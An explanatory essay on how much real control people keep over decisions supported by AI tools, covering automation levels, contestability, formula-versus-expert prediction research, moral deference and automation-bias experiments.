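# Human judgement and the right to contest in AI decision support

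## What does it mean for a person to keep the final say?

AI decision support is software that gives a person evidence, a score, a ranking or a recommendation for a decision they have to make. Banks use it when lending money, American judges when considering whether to release a defendant before trial, and employment offices when dividing their help among jobseekers. Officially, the banker, judge or adviser makes the decision. How much control they have in practice depends on what the tool does and on the conditions in which they work. What a person affected by the decision can do about a wrong result is a separate question.

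Four parties have a part in such a decision. The decision-maker is the person or body that uses the tool and answers for the outcome, such as a caseworker and the benefits agency she works for. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. A reviewer hears any challenge, and may be a senior colleague, an ombudsman or a tribunal. The developer builds the tool. European documents use other words for some of these parties. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls the developer the "provider", the organisation that uses the system the "deployer", and the person at the screen the "operator".

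The developer is easy to overlook because their choices come long before any particular case. Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024), in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, give the example of software that plans delivery routes. Its designers usually minimise distance or time, since those are the classical measures, and rarely consider where the driver would like to stop for lunch. The manager who uses the software knows about the lunch stop and much else that nobody could write down in advance. Because the knowledge is split, the designers and the manager can each assume that an awkward case is the other's responsibility.

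### From evidence to automatic decision

Suppose a woman claims housing benefit. A tool could take part in that decision in at least six ways, from light to heavy.

| Step | What the tool does with her claim | What the caseworker still does |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying evidence | Gathers payslips and tax records and marks where they disagree | Weighs the evidence and decides |
| Scoring | Puts the risk that she is ineligible at 72 out of 100 | Works out what 72 means in her case |
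| Ranking | Places her 40th among 900 claims to investigate | Chooses how far down the list to go |
| Recommending | Proposes a refusal | Accepts or rejects the proposal |
| Deciding unless stopped | Will send a refusal on Friday if nobody objects | Objects in time, or lets it go |
| Deciding alone | Sends the refusal | Nothing before the letter goes out |

The idea of such a ladder goes back to the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 set out ten levels between full human control and full computer control. At the lowest level the computer offers no help. At the next three it offers a complete set of options, a narrower set, and then a single suggestion. Their list, as given in *Autonomy and Unmanned Vehicles Augmented Reactive Mission-Motion Planning Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), also includes the "deciding unless stopped" step, in which the operator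 has a limited time to decline before the machine acts. Several of the top levels differ only in whether the computer reports its action afterwards. Scoring has no level of its own, perhaps because a score is not yet an action.

Some researchers have criticised the idea of ranking automation on a single scale. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split automation into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), so that a system can do nearly everything at one stage and nothing at another. Ben Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a designer can provide high levels of both. For example, a program that searches ten thousand old rulings for the six that bear on a case automates a great deal of work but leaves the judge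 as free as before to decide the case.

A person who picks from a program's shortlist is free to choose only among the options on it. Of the steps on Sheridan's scale of automation, people notice this selection least. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) covers systems in which a person and a program explore data together. In 20 of the 36 papers reviewed, the program offers the user a few options out of the full range. This is a low level of automation on Sheridan's scale, but the user never sees most of the options she might have chosen.

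The ladder measures how much work the tool does, which is only a rough guide to how far the tool determines the outcome. If the benefits agency tells its staff to refuse every claim that scores above 70, any score above 70 is in effect a refusal, even though the tool only calculates the score.

### Two kinds of ethics tool

Some decision support deals with ethics itself, and here two rather different things go by similar names.

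One kind of tool assesses an AI system or proposal through questionnaires, impact assessments or scorecards. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, is a typical example. The team developed its 245 questions from 382 in five existing frameworks, including Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Most are yes-or-no questions. The team concedes that this format encourages a checkbox mentality and asks for evidence behind each answer. In the first trial, members of eight AI project teams answered the questions about their own work.

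The other kind advises on a moral choice in a particular case. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, a prototype for dilemmas such as whether to continue a ten-year-old's chemotherapy when the parents want to stop it. Staff enter about twenty values, such as the likely gain in life expectancy, the risks and the patient's capacity to decide. METHAD returns a number between 0 (strongly against the treatment) and 1 (strongly in favour). Its database held 69 cases, and on cases kept back for testing it agreed with the ethicists' verdict 75% of the time. Those verdicts came from textbooks or from the team's estimate of what an ethics committee would say, so the figure measures how well METHAD imitates committees. It doesn't show whether the committees are right, as Meier and his co-authors acknowledge. They also left fairness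 between patients, including whether a treatment costs too much, for the user to judge.

As a second example, *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model that ranks households for humanitarian aid when there is not enough for everyone. So far, it has been trained only on a synthetic population. Nowak's governing rule is that the system may build a queue for human review but may not reject anyone on its own. A person can veto its choices and set the weights. The rule is sensible, but a household can still miss out on aid because of its rank. If the money runs out after ten thousand households, the one ranked forty thousandth gets nothing, even though nobody has rejected it.

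General-purpose chatbots can also give moral advice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared several large language models with people on who should receive a donor organ. The models' priorities differed sharply from people's, and the models rarely expressed indecision where people did, even when they could choose a coin flip. Additional training on a few examples often improved both. A doctor who consults a model without this training gets a firm answer whether the case is easy or agonising, and so cannot tell from the answer which it is.

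### Formal and effective final say

The final say is the authority to make or change a decision. This authority is formal if it exists on paper and effective if the person has what she needs to use it, and she can easily have one without the other.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers had the formal authority to override it throughout, but according to the European Union briefing, they had too many clients, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

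The conditions missing in Poland are roughly the ones theorists say oversight needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does or its effects. They say its main purpose is to reduce risk, and argue that it works only if the overseer has causal power (she can change the outcome), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (she wants to do the job properly). In an ordinary office, this means the overseer needs authority, information, competence and time, and must not be penalised for disagreeing.

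A person has the final say only if they can actually change the outcome. Sterz and her co-authors warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where everyone ignores the overseer by default. When England's exam regulator used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

The person needs information about the tool as well as the case, though their knowledge need not be perfect. A caseworker who sees a score of 72 should know which facts went into it and where such scores tend to go wrong. She also needs the competence to use that information. Sterz and colleagues leave competence out of their definition because they think it works through the other conditions, but they doubt that anyone could oversee a system effectively without it. Finally, she needs time. Barot (2024),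 in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, notes that people who have very little time to deliberate stay close to the algorithm's suggestion to save effort.

Extra work and the risk of blame can penalise disagreement even without a formal sanction. If a caseworker must write a report each time she departs from the score but not when she follows it, agreeing is easier. She also risks more blame by overriding a correct score, because that mistake is hers alone, whereas part of the fault lies with the tool if she follows a wrong one. Yet Sterz and colleagues point out that having to justify decisions can also make people more attentive, so dropping the report altogether may not be the right solution. An agency could ask for reasons whether she follows the score or departs from it.

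The central worry about decision support is that a person can keep formal authority over a decision that a tool effectively makes. The German company SCHUFA sells banks a score of how creditworthy a customer is, and a bank employee formally granted or refused the loan. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice nevertheless treated the score as an automated decision because, in Barot's account, staff relied on it systematically and never contested it. People can stop contesting a tool's advice because of automation bias, the habit of following a machine's wrong advice because one relies on the machine, or because they are overworked or have nervous managers. This is hard to detect from outside, since a caseworker who agrees with a good tool 95 times in 100 may be judging each case with care or may have stopped judging, and the record of decisions looks the same.

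These conditions determine whether a person is the one deciding, which matters for agency and for blame. She can meet all of them and still make a worse decision than if she had followed the score.

For the decision-maker, human agency is the capacity to form her own judgement of a case and have it affect the decision. Bellenguez and colleagues call responsibility the other side of agency, and conclude that an algorithm cannot carry responsibility because it has no agency. *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that people feel this connection. Its participants oversaw a system in a task that ended in a drone crash, and those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than those with one. These are perceptions, but they fit the account in Sterz and colleagues, where nobody is morally responsible without power, knowledge and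 self-control. An organisation that withholds these from its staff and then blames them for the tool's errors makes them what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to the machine takes the blame and so protects the machine's reputation.

### A judge beforehand, a challenge afterwards

The decision subject never had the final say, so her agency is different. She exercises it when she understands what someone is deciding about her, presents her own facts and reasons, and can get a wrong result changed.

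To contest a decision, a person needs an explanation of how it was made and a justification, meaning the reasons it is right under some norm. For example, "Your recorded income in March was above the limit" explains a refusal, while the rule that sets the limit and the reason it applies to them justify it. They may also want to know about recourse, meaning what they could change about their own situation to get a better answer next time, but that doesn't help if the original answer was wrong. Contestability is the property of a decision or system that lets people challenge it and obliges someone to respond. Without that obligation, the system would only collect complaints. Scholars dispute the details of this definition.

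The two safeguards are a person who judges before the decision takes effect and a person who can challenge it. The housing claim shows that either can exist without the other. Suppose the claimant's employer owed her three months' wages and paid them all in March. The tool treats the lump sum as her normal monthly income and recommends refusing the claim.

In one version of the story, a caseworker spends an hour on the file. She spots the lump sum but misremembers the rule on back pay and refuses the claim. The letter says "not eligible", gives no reasons and mentions no appeal. A person with enough time and full authority judged the case, but the claimant, who could have corrected her in two minutes, has no way to do so.

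In the other version, nobody reads the file before the refusal goes out overnight, but the letter states the income figure and the rule, and includes instructions for reaching a reviewer who can reverse the decision within two weeks. She can point to the back pay and win, but until then she has to find the rent. Another claimant with the same lump sum, who is ill or does not understand the letter, loses the money for good. And if the tool grants a claim it should have refused, the person who gains has little reason to contest it.

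Human review before a decision and the right to contest it afterwards catch different errors. A caseworker who reviews a case beforehand can protect people who would never complain, but she can only use the file and what she already knows. A challenge can bring in facts that only the claimant has, but the claimant has to start it. The reviewer who hears the challenge is subject to the same conditions as the caseworker. If he has four minutes, sees the same score of 72 on his screen and has to explain himself only when he reverses a colleague, the right to contest gives the claimant little protection in practice.

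## Why should a person decide if a formula often predicts better?

Researchers have compared expert judgement with simple formulas for about a century, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. In one of the earliest comparisons, the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported in 1928 on 3,000 people paroled in Illinois. He took 21 facts about each person, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many were favourable. According to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996), three prison psychiatrists predicted successes slightly better than this count but failures much worse, and left many cases undecided.

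The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 such studies in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), and in all of them statistical prediction did at least as well as clinical prediction. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the information in her head, while in statistical prediction a fixed rule combines it. Both can use the same information, including human impressions. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, for example, the rule added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' own interpretations of the patient. It correctly identified 85% of the patients who would not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49%.

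Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour. The clinicians always had at least as much information as the formula, and usually more. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. In an early summary of the same project, Grove and Meehl counted 64 studies in which the formula was clearly better, 64 in which the two were about equally accurate and 8 in which the clinicians were clearly better. They counted a difference as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. The eight studies that favoured the clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and the clinicians' experience made little difference.

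Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it costs less. That is fair if only accuracy and cost matter. But in nearly half of these studies, an organisation that wanted a person's judgement for some other reason would have lost little accuracy by relying on it. The philosophers Bishop and Trout, however, think experts should sometimes hand their cases to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve".

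### Why a crude formula can beat an expert

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) showed that how accurately a formula predicts depends surprisingly little on the exact weight it gives each fact. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the real outcome, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. The "model of the judges" is an equation that imitates each judge's past verdicts. The random weights were random only in size, so each fact still counted in the right direction.

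| Prediction | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

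Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat the fitted weights in three rows out of four, because weights fitted to a small sample reflect chance patterns in it. The equations built to copy the judges also did better than the judges. Random weights did about as well as those equations, so the experts' policy was apparently no better than any other that counted each fact in the right direction. Psychologists had first taken the equations' success to mean that experts have a sound policy and apply it unevenly.

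The judges' figure in the bottom row comes from only 23 students, too few to tell a correlation of 0.19 from one of 0.48 with any confidence. The top row is stronger evidence because it covers 861 patients and 29 clinical psychologists. Five of the psychologists beat equal weights, and none beat the fitted weights.

Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but an equation that combined their coded observations did.

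Adding works because the errors in separate facts partly cancel out. Suppose there are *m* facts on a common scale. Each has some correlation *r*ᵢ with the outcome, and their average correlation with one another is *r̄*. Their plain sum then correlates with the outcome at

$$\frac{\sum r_i}{\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\bar r}}$$

Three facts that each correlate 0.3 with the outcome and 0.2 with one another correlate 0.44 with the outcome when added together. Changing the weights has little effect. Even if *X* and *Y* are unrelated, *X* + 2*Y* and 2*X* + *Y* correlate at 0.8. The facts do need to be on a common scale, since adding a test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 practically ignores the grades. This may be why Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did less well than weighted formulas.

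Experts also disagree with one another, and with their own earlier judgements. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this unwanted variation "noise". They describe an insurance company that asked its underwriters to price the same cases independently. Its executives expected two underwriters' prices to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter handled the case.

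The mean squared error of a set of judgements is the square of the bias (the average error) plus the square of the noise (the scatter around that average). If an office's estimates of claimants' weekly income are £10 too high on average and scatter by £20, the total is 100 + 400 = 500. A formula that is £15 too high every time has more bias but no noise, so its total is only 225. However, the formula makes the same mistake in every file, and that mistake may always hurt the same sort of claimant. Some software also lacks this consistency. A chatbot, for example, can answer the same question differently on different days.

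Some disagreement between judges is not noise. Two judges may agree that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing trial and still disagree about whether that is low enough to release him.

### The broken leg

Meehl supplied the best-known objection to formulas. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the professor's doctor says he has just broken his leg. Nobody would still rely on the equation, because it has no variable for broken legs. The back pay in the housing claim is a fact of this kind. It fully explains why the claimant's income was high in March, and her employer can confirm it.

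Bellenguez and colleagues think such cases are unavoidable. They call an experienced person's knowledge of the exceptions practical wisdom, after Aristotle.

Experts override formulas too often because they mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Reviewing the evidence in *Science* in 1989, Dawes, Meehl and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula make more wrong exceptions than right ones. Suppose a yes-or-no formula is right in 80% of ordinary cases, and a caseworker overrides it 100 times. Ten of these cases are real broken legs, where an unusual fact makes the formula wrong, and she corrects all ten. The other 90 are ordinary cases that merely look special to her. The formula was wrong in 18 of them and right in 72, so she corrects 18 decisions and spoils 72. In total, she corrects 28 decisions and spoils 72.

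A person may never notice that a formula predicts better than she does, because people remember the exceptions they got right. Some judgements also cause the outcome they predict. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who takes some customers for poor tippers, gives them less attention and gets the small tip he expected. A formula's mistakes, by contrast, are easy to spot. Staff at a hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had outperformed it.

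A broken leg is also an unusual fact because anyone can check it and it nearly settles the question by itself. An impression that an applicant is determined has neither quality. An agency could allow overrides for facts like the broken leg and record how they turn out, which would take little more than a clerk to count how many were right and wrong. The record would have gaps, since nobody finds out whether a rejected borrower would have repaid. Overrides can also be unfair to other people. If a university has a fixed number of places, admitting an applicant with a low score because of her special talent means rejecting someone with a higher score whose talents nobody looked into.

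### Predicting an outcome and choosing what matters

In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullets with hollow-point ones, which they thought more likely to stop an attacker. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets caused worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued for particular bullets. Dawes describes how Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman settled the dispute by splitting the question between policymakers and ballistics experts. The policymakers named three things a bullet should do: stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and spare bystanders. The experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the criteria, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people better than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and the city council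 accepted it.

For Dawes, the case shows again that the trick is to know what to look at and then add. But here the equal weights were a compromise between people who disagreed. Psychologists who predict grades can check their weights against the actual grades. No later event could have shown the people of Denver how much an injured suspect matters compared with an officer under fire. Dawes points out that only eight bullets were worth considering, because each of the others was worse than some other bullet, and that any set of weights would have picked one of the eight. The choice among those eight still depended on the weights.

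Some clinicians object that their job is to change what patients do, so predictions are irrelevant. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment is predicting that it will help. This is true, but choosing a treatment also means deciding which risks are worth taking. In their example, a patient considering surgery asks how many people die on the operating table, and thinks that at five in a hundred he might not take the chance. He can learn the risk from statistics, but he decides whether his pain is bad enough to accept it.

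Even accuracy depends on choices like this. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow. A plasma cell share of at least 10% is one criterion for diagnosing myeloma, a blood cancer. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells. If developers train the software on one specialist's labels, it learns that specialist's version of the standard. If they use a majority vote, the labels no longer show which cells were borderline. An accuracy of 94% therefore means 94% agreement with a professional convention. Because plasma cells may be as few as one in a hundred, software can also score well overall while missing many of them. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to raise a false alarm.

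### Judging each case on its own facts

At a fair in Los Angeles, Dawes overheard a young woman complain that a psychology department had rejected her based on numbers, without an interview. She wondered how they could tell what she was like. Dawes's view is that they couldn't, and that an interview would not have helped. A 1943 study supports him. Counsellors predicted new students' college grades after interviewing them and reading their test results and an eight-page personal record. An equation using only an aptitude score and school grades predicted women's college grades as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

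Her complaint need not be about accuracy, though. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022), Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, defends what he calls individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. A statistical model cannot do this because it works by generalising from other cases. Binns concludes that individual justice requires human judgement.

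People generalise, just as formulas do. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even decisions that seem to be about one individual rest on generalisations. A caseworker who doubts a claimant's story does so because of other stories she has heard. Grove and Meehl imagine a dictator who makes you play Russian roulette and choose one of two revolvers. One has a single bullet in its six chambers and the other has five. Although you are unique and will play only once, you would be foolish to ignore the odds.

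Grove and Meehl admit one real difficulty, which is that every person belongs to many groups and the probability changes with the group. A claimant might be a part-time worker, a new tenant and someone with one irregular payslip, and the rate of false claims may differ in all three groups. Someone has to choose which groups to use, and the claimant may have good reasons to object to the choice.

The argument for individual justice is most convincing when the decision is about blame. A court that convicted a man of theft because 95% of people like him are thieves would wrong him, even if the figure was correct. The argument is less convincing for forecasts, such as whether a borrower will repay, because every forecast requires generalising. Binns also acknowledges a drawback to individual justice. The more freely officials respond to each case, the more often two people with the same facts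 get different answers, which is also unjust.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that such arguments amount to a general right. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the demand for reasoned and individual treatment by the state, and the effects on third parties. He finds that none of these justifies a human decision in every case, and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. In statistics, as Gitau explains, a model is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it gives a 70% probability are correct about 70% of the time. Huq means more than this, including protection against discrimination. But a tool can be well calibrated over thousands of claims and still be wrong about the woman with the back pay. She needs a person to look at her payslips, though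 that could happen after a machine has made the first decision.

### Answering for a decision

Someone must answer for a refusal, and Bellenguez and colleagues take this to mean justifying it, amending it or bearing the consequences. This doesn't require a person to judge every case, because the head of an agency can answer for a formula she adopted, just as she answers for the agency's other rules.

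A formula can be easier to defend than a judgement. In 1970 Dawes suggested that a committee at the University of Oregon use a points system to divide fellowship cuts between departments. He was told that one can't systematise human judgement. Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. A short formula also shows exactly why one department lost more than another, while an expert may sincerely give reasons that had little influence on her decision. A large machine-learning model whose workings nobody can follow lacks this advantage.

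Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, thought that comparing results could not settle the question. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished calculation from judgement and argued that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers could do them. He recalled John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, asking what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answering "nothing". Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask. In his view, a judge's understanding comes from living a human life among other people, which no list of facts can replace. In his review, *An Unreasonable Book*, McCarthy called the book moralistic and incoherent. Weizenbaum does conflate the claim that computers lack wisdom, which could change, with the claim that using them as judges is wrong in any case.

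Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) draws the distinction more carefully. He calls what computers do "reckoning" and argues that judgement requires a commitment to the world itself. Someone who judges cares whether her picture of a case is true and takes responsibility for getting it right. A caseworker with this commitment sees the strange income figure for March and phones the employer, while software without it just uses the figure. Smith claims that existing AI systems do not judge, but he does not rule out that a machine could.

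His account describes good judgement well, but a person can care a great deal and still be wrong. Dawes remarks that some of the worst doctors talk with their patients for hours, read no medical journals and grieve at the funerals. A patient might reasonably prefer the right diagnosis from a machine that doesn't care about anything.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

METHAD, the prototype for clinical dilemmas, gives a doctor a number showing how strongly it recommends a treatment. She could accept that number as she accepts a laboratory result, but many philosophers think she would lose something by doing so.

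In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who realises that eating meat raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes him. Even if he is right, she doesn't understand why. She couldn't explain her view or work out what it implies about wearing leather. When she refuses a steak, she acts on her friend's word, not on the reasons why eating it is wrong. Hills thinks understanding such reasons is part of acting well and being a good person.

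David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that other people's interests are at stake. If a doctor has good reason to think a colleague is more likely to be right, insisting on her own view exposes the patient to a greater risk of wrong treatment for the sake of her own moral achievement. Paulina Sliwa writes in *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) that people often ask wiser friends for moral advice, for example when they suspect that self-interest is biasing their judgement, and nobody thinks less of them for it.

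Both sides can be right. A doctor with an urgent case and a wiser colleague should probably defer, even though a doctor who defers throughout her career will never learn to see the reasons for herself. But Enoch's argument only works if she can tell who is wiser. She may have watched her colleague handle hard cases for years. A bank can test a credit formula by counting defaults, but there is no similar count for a moral verdict. METHAD's test measured agreement with ethicists, so a doctor who trusts its number is trusting them, without being able to ask for their reasons. If a tool also gives her reasons and she finds them convincing, she no longer needs to defer.

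### What greater accuracy would change

Suppose AI tools became much better at predicting whatever outcome their designers chose. The broken-leg argument would weaken as the tools took in more of the relevant facts. Once they recognised exceptions better than people do, it would no longer hold, and neither would any other argument that people catch more errors. Weizenbaum's claim that computers lack wisdom would also no longer hold if greater accuracy came with real understanding. The case for deferring to a tool in urgent moral decisions would strengthen, provided people could tell that its moral verdicts had also improved.

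More accurate predictions would not affect other arguments. Better ballistics would not settle how the people of Denver should weigh an officer's safety against a suspect's. Convicting a man because of what similar people do would still wrong him, and someone would still have to answer for the rule an agency uses. Eleanor would still lack understanding even if her friend were never wrong.

However, not all of these arguments require a person to decide each case. A city council can set the formula's weights before any case arises, and an official can answer for a decision after a machine has made it. Only the arguments about blame and moral understanding clearly call for someone to judge the particular case.

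Any tool's accuracy may also have a limit. A dean once complained to Dawes that his formula's correlation of 0.4 with later success was hardly better than the admissions committee's 0.2, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that it was remarkable to predict even 16% of the variation in young people's careers, and that there was no reason to assume the other 84% was predictable. If he is right, even the best formula will misjudge many applicants, and a committee reading the same files will not be able to tell which ones.

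## Does the person with the last word actually decide?

Governments often let public bodies use an algorithm if a person oversees its decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 documents that discuss such oversight, including laws, bills, official guidance and the manuals of American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

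Green objects to all three approaches. He argues that people cannot do what these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty tools look safe.

His evidence on the first point shows that people make mistakes both in accepting a tool's output and in overriding it. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often override a tool's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. A score can also influence people who think they have given it only the weight it deserves. In experiments with simulated cases, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to the other factors they had to consider.

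Part of the difficulty is that an agency buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff, then relies on the same staff to catch the tool's errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called such problems the "ironies of automation". Green thinks it is harder to judge whether a prediction is good than to make one.

Staff do sometimes catch a tool's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers who screen calls about child neglect see a score that estimates how likely the child is to end up in care. For a time, a technical fault put wrong scores on their screens. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the workers followed the wrong scores less readily than the right ones. The workers also had the caller's account, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. Green cites this study as an exception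 to the general pattern.

His second objection is clearest in a Wisconsin case. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the program's errors, and upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because the score can only improve sentencing by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may not change any.

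Officials can also switch between the two descriptions of a tool as it suits them. Austria's employment service praised its jobseeker-sorting algorithm as objective and precise. When the public objected, the service called it a mere "second opinion".

### Making the agency prove its case

Green proposes supervising tools through "institutional oversight", which requires an agency to justify a tool before using it. The agency would first explain in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in testing. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion. People should decide alone when the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor.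 In the mixed cases, people should decide, and use the algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

The agency would also need evidence that its staff can oversee the tool. Green suggests testing this with laypeople, then with practitioners, and monitoring overrides once the tool is in use. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

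In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price treat correcting errors as only one of the jobs that a person in an automated system may have. The person may also be there to give reasons, treat the people affected with dignity, slow the process down or answer for the result. A caseworker who never improves on the tool's accuracy could still do any of these. But the agency would have to say which job it wants done before anyone could test whether she does it.

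### What happens when the advice is wrong

A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed automation bias in 27 radiologists, who rated mammograms while looking at suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) reports that the suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The radiologists saw a suggestion in both conditions, so each drop combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice.

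More recent experiments found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with estimates from an AI system. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate. The team counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, matching the AI. In another 29, the AI's estimate moved an expert from wrong to right.

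On average, though, the AI brought the experts closer to the truth, from about 14 percentage points off to about 12. A ten-second countdown did not make the experts cross to the wrong side more often, but when they did, they were further off (28 points on average, compared with 19 without the countdown). Some of the 38 errors may be ordinary noise unrelated to the AI, since nobody in this experiment repeated the task without it to show how much the experts' estimates vary.

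Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed everything they needed, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9%.

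The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. The public took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The public also got only 52% of the practice questions right, about the same as guessing, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. But the difference remained when Kahn and colleagues allowed for practice scores. The cadets were also better at judging the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when told that it was thoroughly tested, while being told this made almost no difference to the public.

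### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the difference comes from which cases the researchers counted. Suppose a tool gives a doctor wrong advice in 12 of 40 cases and misleads her in six of them. That is 50% of the cases with wrong advice but 15% of all cases. The mammography figures cover only the cases with wrong advice, while the pathologists' 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right. The figures of 3.9% and 9% also include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public.

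Whether people answer before seeing the advice probably matters too. The cadets gave their own answers before they saw it, and the pathologists gave theirs two weeks before. The radiologists saw the suggestion along with the image. They also had to choose the exact category, whereas the pathologists' estimates could be far off and still fall on the correct side of 25%.

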